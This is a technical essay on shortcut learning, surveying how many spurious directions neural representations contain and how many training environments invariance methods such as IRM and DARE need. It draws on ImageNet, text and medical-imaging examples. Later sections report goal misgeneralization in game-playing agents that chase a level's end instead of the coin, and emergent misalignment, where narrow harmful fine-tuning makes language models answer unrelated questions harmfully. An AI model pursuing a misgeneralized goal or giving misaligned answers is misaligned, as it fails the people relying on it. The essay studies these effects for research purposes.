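For invariance learning, the relevant spurious directions are those in the layer whose output the method receives. For ISR, this is the frozen representation before the last layer. If IRM trains the whole network, its input is the image itself and the representation changes during training, so a low count in an ERM network may no longer hold. Penalizing one shortcut could lead the network to learn another that ERM had ignored because the first was easier.

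Choosing the most compressed layer also has a drawback. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* found that earlier layers are often more useful on new kinds of data. The experiments with coloured digits suggest the same drawback, since forcing the representation into fewer directions degraded information about the digit rather than the colour.

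## Does the finding hold beyond benchmarks with one labelled shortcut?

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI each contain one shortcut that researchers chose and labelled. When researchers searched ImageNet without choosing shortcuts in advance, they found hundreds. Each may occupy only one direction, but the total grows with the number of classes. Studies of text, game-playing agents and language models provide less evidence about the number of dimensions, because most vary a single shortcut or examine a behaviour rather than a spurious feature.

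### Hundreds of shortcuts in ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for what they call harmful features, which make a network predict a class that isn't in the picture. A bird feeder without a bird can be enough for the network to predict "hummingbird", and graffiti can be enough for "freight car".

If $h$ is the representation and $w_k$ holds the last layer's weights for class $k$, the search starts from

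$$\psi_k = w_k \odot h,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Apart from a constant, the coordinates of $\psi_k$ add up to the network's score for the class. With $h = (2, 1, 3)$ and $w_k = (1, 2, 0)$, for example, $\psi_k = (2, 2, 0)$ and the score is 4. The third coordinate drops out because the class doesn't use it, so the search covers only variation that affects the score. It has four steps:

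1. Find the principal directions of $\psi_k$ over the training images of class $k$. Each direction contributes its own part of the score.
2. For each of the 128 leading directions, start from a grey image and alter it to raise that direction's part of the score. The result shows what the direction responds to.
3. Keep the ten directions whose altered images the network assigns to the class most confidently.
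4. Show a person these images, together with the five training images that score highest on each direction. The person marks a direction as spurious if the images consistently highlight something other than the class object.

The second step produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network, so Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. The fourth step took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

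Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object, and three other ordinary ImageNet networks also misclassified them. They kept only photographs that the networks got wrong, so the result shows that these mistakes happen but doesn't measure how often.

Each of the 322 features corresponds to one direction only because principal component analysis returns single directions. If all 322 are independent, they take up about 16% of the 2,048 dimensions, and IRM's guarantee would require at least 323 environments. At the same rate of 0.322 features per class, about 6,400 classes would fill the whole representation.

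Overlap between classes would lower the total. Neuhaus and colleagues mention that twigs are a spurious feature for several kinds of bird. If every feature served three classes in this way, 322 would shrink to about 107. Features can also overlap partially. Suppose that $n$ directions of length 1 all have the same cosine $c$ with one another. The participation ratio of the set is then

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)c^2}.$$

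For $n = 322$, this gives about 76 when $c = 0.1$ and about 11 when $c = 0.3$. Modest overlap would make the shortcuts look low-dimensional by this measure, but the 322 directions would still be linearly independent, and all of them count in the theorems.

More classes also provide more averages to compare. The ISR-Multiclass formula gives a requirement of only two environments for 1,000 classes and 322 spurious dimensions. This assumes that the class averages, taken together, shift along all 322 directions. If hummingbirds have three spurious directions and their average shifts only along those, finding them takes four environments.

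Two findings suggest that 322 is too low. The earlier search that produced the Salient ImageNet dataset used looser criteria and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. A single object can also occupy more than one direction. For example, one component picks out the 15% of hummingbird training images in which the feeder is visible, and another picks out a further 15% that show part of a feeder.

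Neuhaus and colleagues also cancelled the positive contribution of each spurious direction to its class's score. They then measured how often a real picture of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a picture with only the spurious feature. This rose from 0.630 to 0.763 in the network they had searched. Some of the shortfall from 1 is probably ordinary error, since that network is only 57% accurate on ImageNet, but the search may also have missed some directions that carry spurious information.

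Researchers can also miss shortcuts by looking only at the highest-scoring images. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognize squares, ovals and hearts in data where squares tended to be on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" showed large squares, with no sign of the position shortcut. Of six images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left.

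### Suppressing one shortcut among several

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has an urban or country background and an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25%.

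The table shows how many points of accuracy each method loses when one or both shortcuts fail, compared with its accuracy on data like the training set.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DFR | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
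| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for only one shortcut, both methods became less sensitive to that shortcut and more sensitive to the other. The earlier example with three attributes predicts this failure when the data are balanced for just one attribute.

The 45-point loss that remains when DFR has both labels is less convincing. It implies about 44% accuracy when both shortcuts fail, whereas *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports 86.9% for DFR's worst group on the same dataset, and Ghaznavi and colleagues reported 79.6%. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues used shortcut labels for the training set, where the rarest combinations have very few images.

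Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across a wide range of networks was 10.7 points. They report that suppressing one of ImageNet's shortcuts often strengthens another, but some of the differences are tiny. For example, retraining the last layer on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, a difference of only three images because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

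Alavi's theory explains how fixing one shortcut can hurt even if the network doesn't rely more on the other. In the simplest case, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. The prediction is correct if the total is positive. Suppose the car contributes 2. A shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time contributes $\log 19 \approx 2.94$, as in the earlier example.

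| Picture | Score using both shortcuts | Score after removing the object |
|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 7.88 | 4.94 |
| Unusual background | 2.00 | −0.94 |
| Unusual object | 2.00 | 4.94 |
| Both unusual | −3.88 | −0.94 |

The weight on the background is 2.94 in both columns. Pictures with an unusual background become errors because the object no longer offsets the background. The lowest score still rises, from −3.88 to −0.94, and Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. A wider accuracy gap, like those on UrbanCars, therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the remaining shortcut.

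Alavi tested this on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. An ERM network trained from scratch was 99.2% accurate on similar data and 0% accurate on its worst group. Making all four shortcuts random in the training images raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. Refitting only the last layer of the ERM network on such images gave 19.0%, and DFR gave 43.6%, both worse than guessing. The ERM network apparently hadn't learned the core features well enough for a new last layer to use them.

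Pretraining seems to be the deciding factor. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ERM, 95.7% after refitting the last layer on edited images, and 98.2% after retraining the whole network on those images.

When the cat and dog pictures had eight shortcuts, making four of them random lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four failed. So removing some shortcuts gave no protection against the rest. The eight were also hard to detect one at a time, because changing one rarely changed the prediction when the other seven still favoured the original prediction. A test that looked only for changed predictions found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight.

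These results don't show how many directions the shortcuts occupy. Alavi chose to plant eight shortcuts and measured their effects on the score rather than on the representation.

### Two environments for text shortcuts

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM in almost the same setting as the one discussed in the reply to the objection. They froze DistilBERT, a language model that turns each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. Every experiment had two training environments and one type of shortcut.

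They created the shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they used the label to choose which of a few neutral words, such as "moon" or "sun", to insert throughout the text. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they selected texts so that an existing property, such as length, correlated with the label. For the first and third types, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. At test time, they reversed the shortcut.

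The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then for IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word depends on the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Word depends on a hidden cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection of texts | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data that resembled the training set. The results for the hidden cause are less certain. In the runs that Grunenwald and colleagues used to choose the strength of IRM's penalty, ERM did better than IRM with this type of shortcut on every dataset and at every level of label noise. They also chose the strength based on accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which someone facing an unknown shift wouldn't have.

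Two environments were enough here, but the design guarantees that the environments differ in very few directions. Within one class, let $m_1$ be the average representation of the texts in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and $m_0$ the average of the others. In an environment where a share $p$ of the texts agree, the class average is

$$p\,m_1 + (1 - p)\,m_0 = m_0 + p\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Changing $p$ moves each class's average along a single line. A hundred environments built this way would still reveal only one direction per class, even if the shortcut affected all 768 coordinates. The averages in the test environment, where $p = 0$, are on the same lines. A perpendicular direction may carry plenty of information about the shortcut, but the class average doesn't shift along it in training or in the test, so the experiment hardly penalizes IRM for using it.

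The same applies to a more realistic test on the biographies from the erasure experiments. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse, and sampled the biographies so that people had the usual gender for their profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels so that gender could compete with the much stronger clues to the profession. In the test data, everyone had the less usual gender for their profession. Averaged over ten pairs, IRM raised accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%, although accuracy reached only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals.

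In this experiment, the reliability of pronouns, first names and other cues rose and fell together because the sampling depended on a single gender label. If biographies from a new source used pronouns differently but had the same link between names and professions, their class averages could lie off the line.

Another experiment reveals more than one direction. Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name in 5% of film reviews, usually with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then tested misleading names, with Freeman in negative reviews and Sandler in positive ones. With ERM, the misleading names lowered accuracy on both kinds of review, so Freeman's name pushed predictions towards "positive" and Sandler's pushed them towards "negative". With the strongest IRM penalty, Freeman's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points,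 but Sandler's raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points, so both names pushed predictions towards "positive".

This could hardly have happened if the two names had moved the frozen representation along the same line. In that case, if they pushed a linear score in opposite directions under one set of weights, they would do so under every other set, unless the effect vanished. The environments explain the pattern, because they differed only in how often one name replaced the other. Comparing them could therefore reveal how the two names' effects differ, but not what the effects share. IRM seems to have removed the difference and kept the shared part. This inference is rough because it relies on changes in accuracy instead of the representations. Still, it suggests that a shortcut with two values took up at least two directions and that the two environments exposed only one of them.

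IRM has done worse when researchers did not design the environments around a shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of natural shifts, where IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In another 2021 study they cite, IRM helped little when the genres of MultiNLI served as environments, but it helped more when the researchers made the environments differ in a known bias.

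### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which choose actions to earn rewards, can also learn shortcuts. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, but usually ignored the coin. Here the coin is the core feature and the end of the level is the spurious one.

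An agent can pick up some coins just because they are in its way. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.1% of levels with moved coins, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made the agent far more likely to go for it, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

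The 2% figure is a share of levels rather than a number of environments, so it doesn't show that very little variety is needed. With 100,000 training levels, the number used in *CoinRun*, it would mean 2,000 levels with moved coins. The required share also depends on the task. In Waterbirds, 5% of the pictures break the correlation and ERM still relies on the background.

Nor does the result show how many shortcuts the agent had learned. It might have been following "move right", "go to the wall" or both. A randomly placed coin breaks both rules at once, just as a balanced dataset makes every property of the background useless. (Langosco and colleagues did separate the two rules in further experiments, which favoured "move right".)

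The shortcut was harder to remove in mazes, where the reward was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top right corner of each maze and varied the region's size. The agents kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal representations of one of these agents, whose training mazes always had the cheese within five squares of the corner. About halfway through the network, the representation consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They found 11 channels in which high values mark the position of the cheese. Replacing the values in those channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner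 in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

The 11 channels track the intended goal, the cheese, rather than the spurious one, the corner, so their small number doesn't support a low-dimensional spurious subspace. They also contain 2,816 values, and different values rise when the cheese is in a different place, so a channel can't be counted as a single direction. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

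They did find a direction for the corner by extending a maze so that its reachable top right-hand point was higher up, then taking the difference between the agent's representations of the original and extended mazes. Adding this difference strengthened the spurious goal, making the agent more likely to head for the corner. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, so this one direction was not enough to remove the goal.

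### Directions in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Soligo and others, who extracted a "misalignment direction" from such models as a difference between average activations. Adding this direction made misaligned answers more common, and removing it made them less common. Directions from models with different training data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other.

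As with erasure, a difference between two averages is a single direction by construction. But the agreement between models is informative, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of coordinates would have cosines near zero. Li, Dai and colleagues used two models, Olmo and Qwen, each with about 32 billion parameters, to test how far the agreement extends.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
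|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when the datasets have a similar format, but can be almost perpendicular when the formats differ. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made misaligned answers more common. So one direction covers the advice-style datasets, but covering the code dataset as well takes at least two.

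Other studies find partial overlap. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares how fine-tuning changes activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts, and finds moderate to high overlap between the subspaces of these changes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces the misalignment direction to individual attention heads in three fine-tuned versions of one small model. Three heads recurred in the same positions, and their activations were partly interchangeable between versions.

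All these studies concern a behaviour rather than a property of the input. Even if one direction controlled misalignment in every model, shortcuts in the training data could still occupy several. Prompt format is closer to a spurious feature. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. But they didn't measure how many directions encode the format.

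Work on language models gives a reason not to equate the number of features with the number of dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) challenges the assumption that every feature lies along a single line, and searches for features that need several dimensions. For instance, a network could place the days of the week on a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A circle spans two dimensions, so a spurious feature with this shape would add two to $d_s$.

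According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a single layer can also hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that the next layer can easily read, as long as only a few are active for any one input. Hundreds of shortcuts like those in ImageNet might therefore fit into a subspace with far fewer dimensions. That would reduce $d_s$, but core features could be stored in the same subspace, and removing it would then remove them too.

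Reward models would provide a more direct test than emergent misalignment. A reward model learns to score a language model's answers from comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers. If one group of people tends to choose longer answers and another doesn't, length is a spurious feature in the sense of the theorems, and the groups are environments. Finding a single "length direction" in the last layer wouldn't be informative, because a model with one output score uses only one direction there. It would be better to use the design suggested for 200 hospitals, replacing hospitals with groups of raters and class averages with the average difference between chosen and rejected answers.

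## Do few spurious directions mean that few environments are enough?

The theorems require fewer environments when there are fewer spurious directions. But the available environments must also shift every one of those directions, by enough to detect with limited data. Both conditions are hard to check with data from only three hospitals.

### The reply at its strongest

The reply is most convincing when we train a network with ERM, freeze the representation, and apply an invariance method only to the last layer. In the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, $d_s$ then counts the spurious directions in the representation rather than all the ways two photographs can differ. If all 2,048 directions of ResNet-50 were spurious, leaving no room for core features, IRM would need 2,049 environments. It would need 11 with ten spurious directions and two with one.

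The best evidence for this version is in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who also proved the theorem. They asked whether networks fail in new environments because they learn the wrong features or because they weight good features badly. They used four datasets from DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. In each dataset, the network trains on several environments, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches, and is tested on another, such as photographs.

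Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments and froze it. They then "cheated" by fitting a new last layer to data from all the environments, including images from the test environment that were not used for testing. This improved on the best existing methods by 10 to 15%, and usually did nearly as well as training the whole network on the same data. The same step did not ensure good results on a network that had not been fine-tuned, so having 2,048 features to choose from does not explain the gain by itself.

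They also proposed a way to find a good last layer without cheating. Domain-adjusted regression (DARE) whitens the features separately in each environment and fits one classifier $\beta$ to the results:

$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\left[\ell(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2} x,\ y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{softmax}\left(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\right) = \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1} \ \text{ for every } e,$$

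where $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The constraint forces the average representation of each environment to give every class the same probability. In their linear model, this amounts to projecting out the directions in which the environments' averages vary.

DARE's guarantee is gentler than IRM's. Suppose the environments' averages are random, with covariance $\Sigma_b$. If there are at least as many environments as the rank of $\Sigma_b$, DARE finds the best predictor exactly. With fewer, its excess loss shrinks in proportion to

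$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{E}}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_b)}{\|\Sigma_b\|},$$

once $E$ reaches $r$. Here $r$ is another version of effective rank, the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction. If three directions have variance 1 and another 97 have variance 0.01, the rank is 100 but $r$ is only 3.97. This is the kind of result the reply needs, because weak directions hardly add to $r$.

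The square root falls slowly, though. In this example it falls from about 1 with four environments to 0.5 with 16 and 0.25 with 64. The full bound also divides by the smallest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues of $\Sigma_b$, so it becomes infinite when two are equal, as many are here. I would use the bound as a guide to how the error behaves rather than to decide how many hospitals to recruit.

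DARE's theorem also covers a different kind of shift from IRM's. Its guarantee applies to shifts that move a whole environment, such as a scanner that produces darker images, not to changes in how the token relates to the diagnosis. In the earlier hospital example, pneumonia cases at hospital P averaged $(3, 1)$ on the token and contrast coordinates, and healthy cases averaged $(-3, -1)$. If the two are equally common, the overall average is zero, so DARE's constraint removes nothing.

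The other main support for using few environments comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which reports that two were often enough. It suggests that in such problems only the causal features can have the same relation to the label in both environments. After training on two environments of coloured digits, IRM was 66.9% accurate when the correlation between colour and label was reversed, compared with 17.1% for ERM.

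The cheating experiment shows that a good last layer exists, but not that training on a few environments is enough to find it. The table gives accuracy on the frozen features without cheating, averaged over the test environments.

| Dataset | Training environments | ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 3 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 3 | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 3 | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
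| DomainNet | 5 | 40.1% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

The largest gain over ERM is about three points, so most of the possible improvement remained. Some of that improvement may be impossible for any invariance method, because a last layer fitted to the test environment can also use cues that work only in that environment.

### Every direction has to shift

The matrix $\mathcal{F}$ of Zhou and colleagues, which collects the differences between environments, has rank at most $E - 1$. In their model, with unlimited data, the environments generally identify the core features if $\mathcal{F}$ has full rank on the spurious subspace. With limited data, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(\mathcal{F})$ matters more, because it measures how much the environments differ in the direction where they differ least.

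The three hospitals from the earlier example, with averages $(3, 1)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(0, 1)$, give

$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & -2 \\ -2 & 8 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are about 14.6 and 7.4. If the third hospital averaged $(2.1, 2)$ instead, it would lie almost on the line through the other two. The rank would still be two, but the smaller eigenvalue would be about 0.01. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to $1/\lambda_{\min}(\mathcal{F})$, so the second set of hospitals would need about 740 times as much.

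Coloured digits show the same effect with a single shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) starts with two training environments in which colour and label have correlations of 90% and 80%, and a test environment at −90%. Adding a third training environment at 70% left the worst-case accuracy far below the typical one. Adding one at −80% instead largely closed the gap. If we treat these percentages as shifts along one direction, $\mathcal{F}$ is a single number, which is 0.01 for the original pair, 0.06 with the 70% environment added, and 5.46 with the −80% environment added instead. Two environments are enough for one direction in theory, but in practice it also matters how far apart they are.

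Zhou and colleagues also propose a rough measure of diversity that can be computed without knowing the spurious subspace. For each coordinate of an ERM network's representation, they compute its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. The measure, $\hat\gamma$, is the median of these differences across coordinates.

| Dataset and setting | $\hat\gamma$ | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, IRM |
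|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, same colour bias in each environment | 0.12 | 54% | 61% |
| Coloured digits, very different biases | 0.45 | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA, strong bias | 0.18 | 76% | 82% |
| CelebA, no bias | 0.38 | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds, strong bias | 0.22 | 68% | 74% |
| Waterbirds, no bias | 0.42 | 84% | 86% |

The measure rises with IRM's accuracy in all three cases. But on CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting lowers the spurious bias from 0.9 to 0, which also helps ordinary training (ERM). IRM's lead over ERM shrinks from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds. Only the coloured-digit experiment varies the difference between environments, and IRM's lead barely changes there. IRM was already seven points ahead when the environments had the same colour bias, so those seven points can't come from a difference in bias.

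The median is also a strange choice for testing the reply, because it means $\hat\gamma$ doesn't measure the number of spurious directions. If ten of 2,048 coordinates are spurious and the rest are stable, the median reflects the stable ones and stays near zero, however strongly the ten shift. But the median can be high when a single spurious direction involves every coordinate.

A defender of the reply can accept all this and recommend choosing environments for variety. Zhou and colleagues' artificial data suggest that this can work well. Their default setting has four core coordinates, 16 spurious ones and four environments, although full rank would take 17 environments. Increasing the diversity parameter from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of core coordinates that the learner picked correctly from 20% to 100%. This is possible because each feature has its own coordinate, so the learner can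 check them one at a time. If every spurious coordinate shifts, two environments can expose all 16. But a trained network mixes its features, and the learner isn't given the coordinates that separate them.

Another option is to manufacture environments. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) sketches a way to do this for language models. The model lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that might change the answer to a question, then answers under each of them. Environments would then be easy to produce, but they would vary only in the perspectives and factors the model lists.

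### Finding one direction takes data

Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem about IRM assumes unlimited data from each environment. With limited data, it is not enough to know that there is one spurious direction, because the learner still has to find out which one it is. For a model with $d$ coordinates and a core subspace of dimension $k$, Zhou and colleagues derive a critical sample size per environment:

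$$n^* = C_0\, \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

Specifying a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space takes $k(d-k)$ independent quantities. The separation $\gamma$ is the largest difference between environments in the shift of any spurious coordinate, in units of the noise. With fewer than $n^*/2$ examples, every method has substantial worst-case error. With more than $2n^*$ examples, a suitable method's error falls in proportion to $k(d-k)/(nE\gamma^2)$.

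The theorem requires $\mathcal{F}$ to have full rank, so it applies to two environments only when there is one spurious direction ($k = d - 1$). The table sets the unknown constant $C_0$ to 1.

| Coordinates | Spurious directions | Environments | $\gamma$ | Examples per environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 6,400 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 102,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 150 |
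| 2,048 | 10 | 11 | 0.4 | 11,600 |

Two hospitals may therefore be enough in principle but still have too few X-rays. The case in the first row requires more than 4,795 images, the size of the whole Waterbirds training set.

Fewer examples can be enough. The requirement is inversely proportional to $\gamma^2$, so at $\gamma = 2$ the figure in the first row drops to about 256 examples per environment. Researchers can reduce the representation to 50 principal components before they compare environments, though this may discard core features. A method can also help without locating the direction precisely. In the earlier test of ISR-Mean on Waterbirds, environment labels for 10% of the images, about 480, preserved most of the improvement.

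Zhou and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits also suggests that the amount of data can be the limiting factor. With 500 training images, IRM was 10 points less accurate than a network trained on grey digits, but with 2,000 the gap was two points. However, ERM reached 90% accuracy with 2,000 images, so colour did much less harm in this version than in IRM's original experiment.

### Can a fast algorithm find it?

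Even with enough data, the calculation might take too long. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same nonzero best linear predictor in two environments. Checking one set is easy, but 2,048 variables have more than $10^{616}$ subsets. NP-hard means that an algorithm that was fast on every instance would also give a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which most researchers expect no fast algorithm. The problem remains NP-hard even when the environments uniquely determine the right variables.

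Zhou and colleagues have a related result that holds with two environments and one shifting coordinate, which is the best case for the reply. Their data have two parts:

- A block $Z$ of many coordinates has the same distribution in every environment. It contains one hidden direction that predicts the label and involves only a few of the coordinates.
- A single coordinate $W = \mu^{(e)} Y + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise, has a link with the label $Y$ that differs between environments.

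Zhou and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can find the hidden direction in $Z$, although an exhaustive search can find it from a reasonable amount of data. A fast algorithm for recovering the invariant direction from the combined data could also be used to find the one in $Z$, which would contradict the assumption. The assumption resembles known conjectures about finding hidden structure in random networks, but they say it does not follow from them. In their experiments on other artificial data, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

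This result is weaker evidence about spurious directions than it seems, because the difficulty lies in finding the core feature in $Z$, which would be just as hard without a shortcut. The coordinate $W$ is easy to spot and delete, since it is the only one whose covariance with the label changes between environments. On the standard benchmarks, logistic regression on balanced data finds the core features easily, as DFR showed.

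Gu and colleagues' result concerns the worst case, which extra assumptions can avoid. ISR-Mean, for instance, needs only an eigenvalue calculation because it assumes that the averages of the core features stay fixed. Gu and colleagues also propose a fast method that penalizes each variable according to how much predictions that use it vary across environments. This method provably works when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. A low dimension may therefore reduce computing time as well as the number of environments needed.

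### How would anyone know that the number is small?

Most low counts of spurious directions come from labelled attributes. For example, when researchers know which pictures show water, they can find the direction for water by fitting a probe or comparing average representations. But anyone who has those labels can also balance the data and retrain the last layer, without invariance learning or separate environments. Without the labels, researchers can't count the spurious directions, so they can't tell whether three hospitals are enough training environments.

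Generalizing from labelled benchmarks to unlabelled data does not avoid this circularity when the labelled attribute has two values. Removing one direction always hides such an attribute from linear probes, so its labels always give a count of one direction. Generalizing would also be reasonable only if the labelled shortcuts resembled the unlabelled ones.

Comparing environments requires knowing only where each picture came from. Many environments are needed to establish that a few are enough, but only one group has to collect them. For example, a consortium with 200 hospitals could measure the spectrum of differences for chest X-rays once, and groups with five hospitals could then rely on the result.

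A smaller group could also run a partial check by setting one hospital aside, finding the span of the differences between the others, and measuring how much of its difference from them lies outside that span. With P at $(3, 1)$ and Q at $(1, 3)$, the span is the line along $(1, -1)$. The difference between P and R is $(3, 0)$, and half of its squared length lies outside that line, so R adds a second direction. If several new hospitals added nothing beyond sampling noise, a low count would become plausible, though the evidence would be weaker if all the hospitals bought their scanners from the same supplier.

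### Directions that hardly moved in training

Suppose the consortium finds that three directions account for most of the variation between hospitals, and removes them. The 97 weak directions from the DARE example remain, each with variance 0.01. If the vector of the last layer's weights on these directions has length 1, a new hospital drawn from the same population typically shifts the output by about 0.1, which is harmless.

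However, that hospital's shift, spread across all 97 weak directions, has a total length of about 1 along them. If a shift that long pointed along the classifier's weights, the output would move by about 1, ten times as much. The original theorems guard against this case and against much larger shifts. Effective rank is useful for describing typical new hospitals, but a guarantee that the classifier ignores spurious features depends on the exact rank.

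DARE's worst-case theorem involves the same trade-off. It allows a new environment to change without limit in directions where the training averages varied, but only by a limited amount in other directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider a restriction like this unavoidable, because no method can learn to handle a kind of variation that never appeared in training.

This tradeoff is reasonable for many uses, because data from a new hospital is rarely chosen to make a model fail. But good average accuracy does not show that the leftover directions are harmless. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for subsets where better accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with better accuracy on new data. It found such subsets across the benchmarks, and the images in them shared recognizable features.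 Average accuracy could likewise hide a weak direction that matters for one kind of patient.

### Invariance methods against ERM

If a few environments were enough in ordinary data, invariance methods should beat ERM on DomainBed. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on its seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best results. Lopez-Paz, who helped invent IRM, wrote in December 2026 that the evidence that IRM outperforms ERM "was limited".

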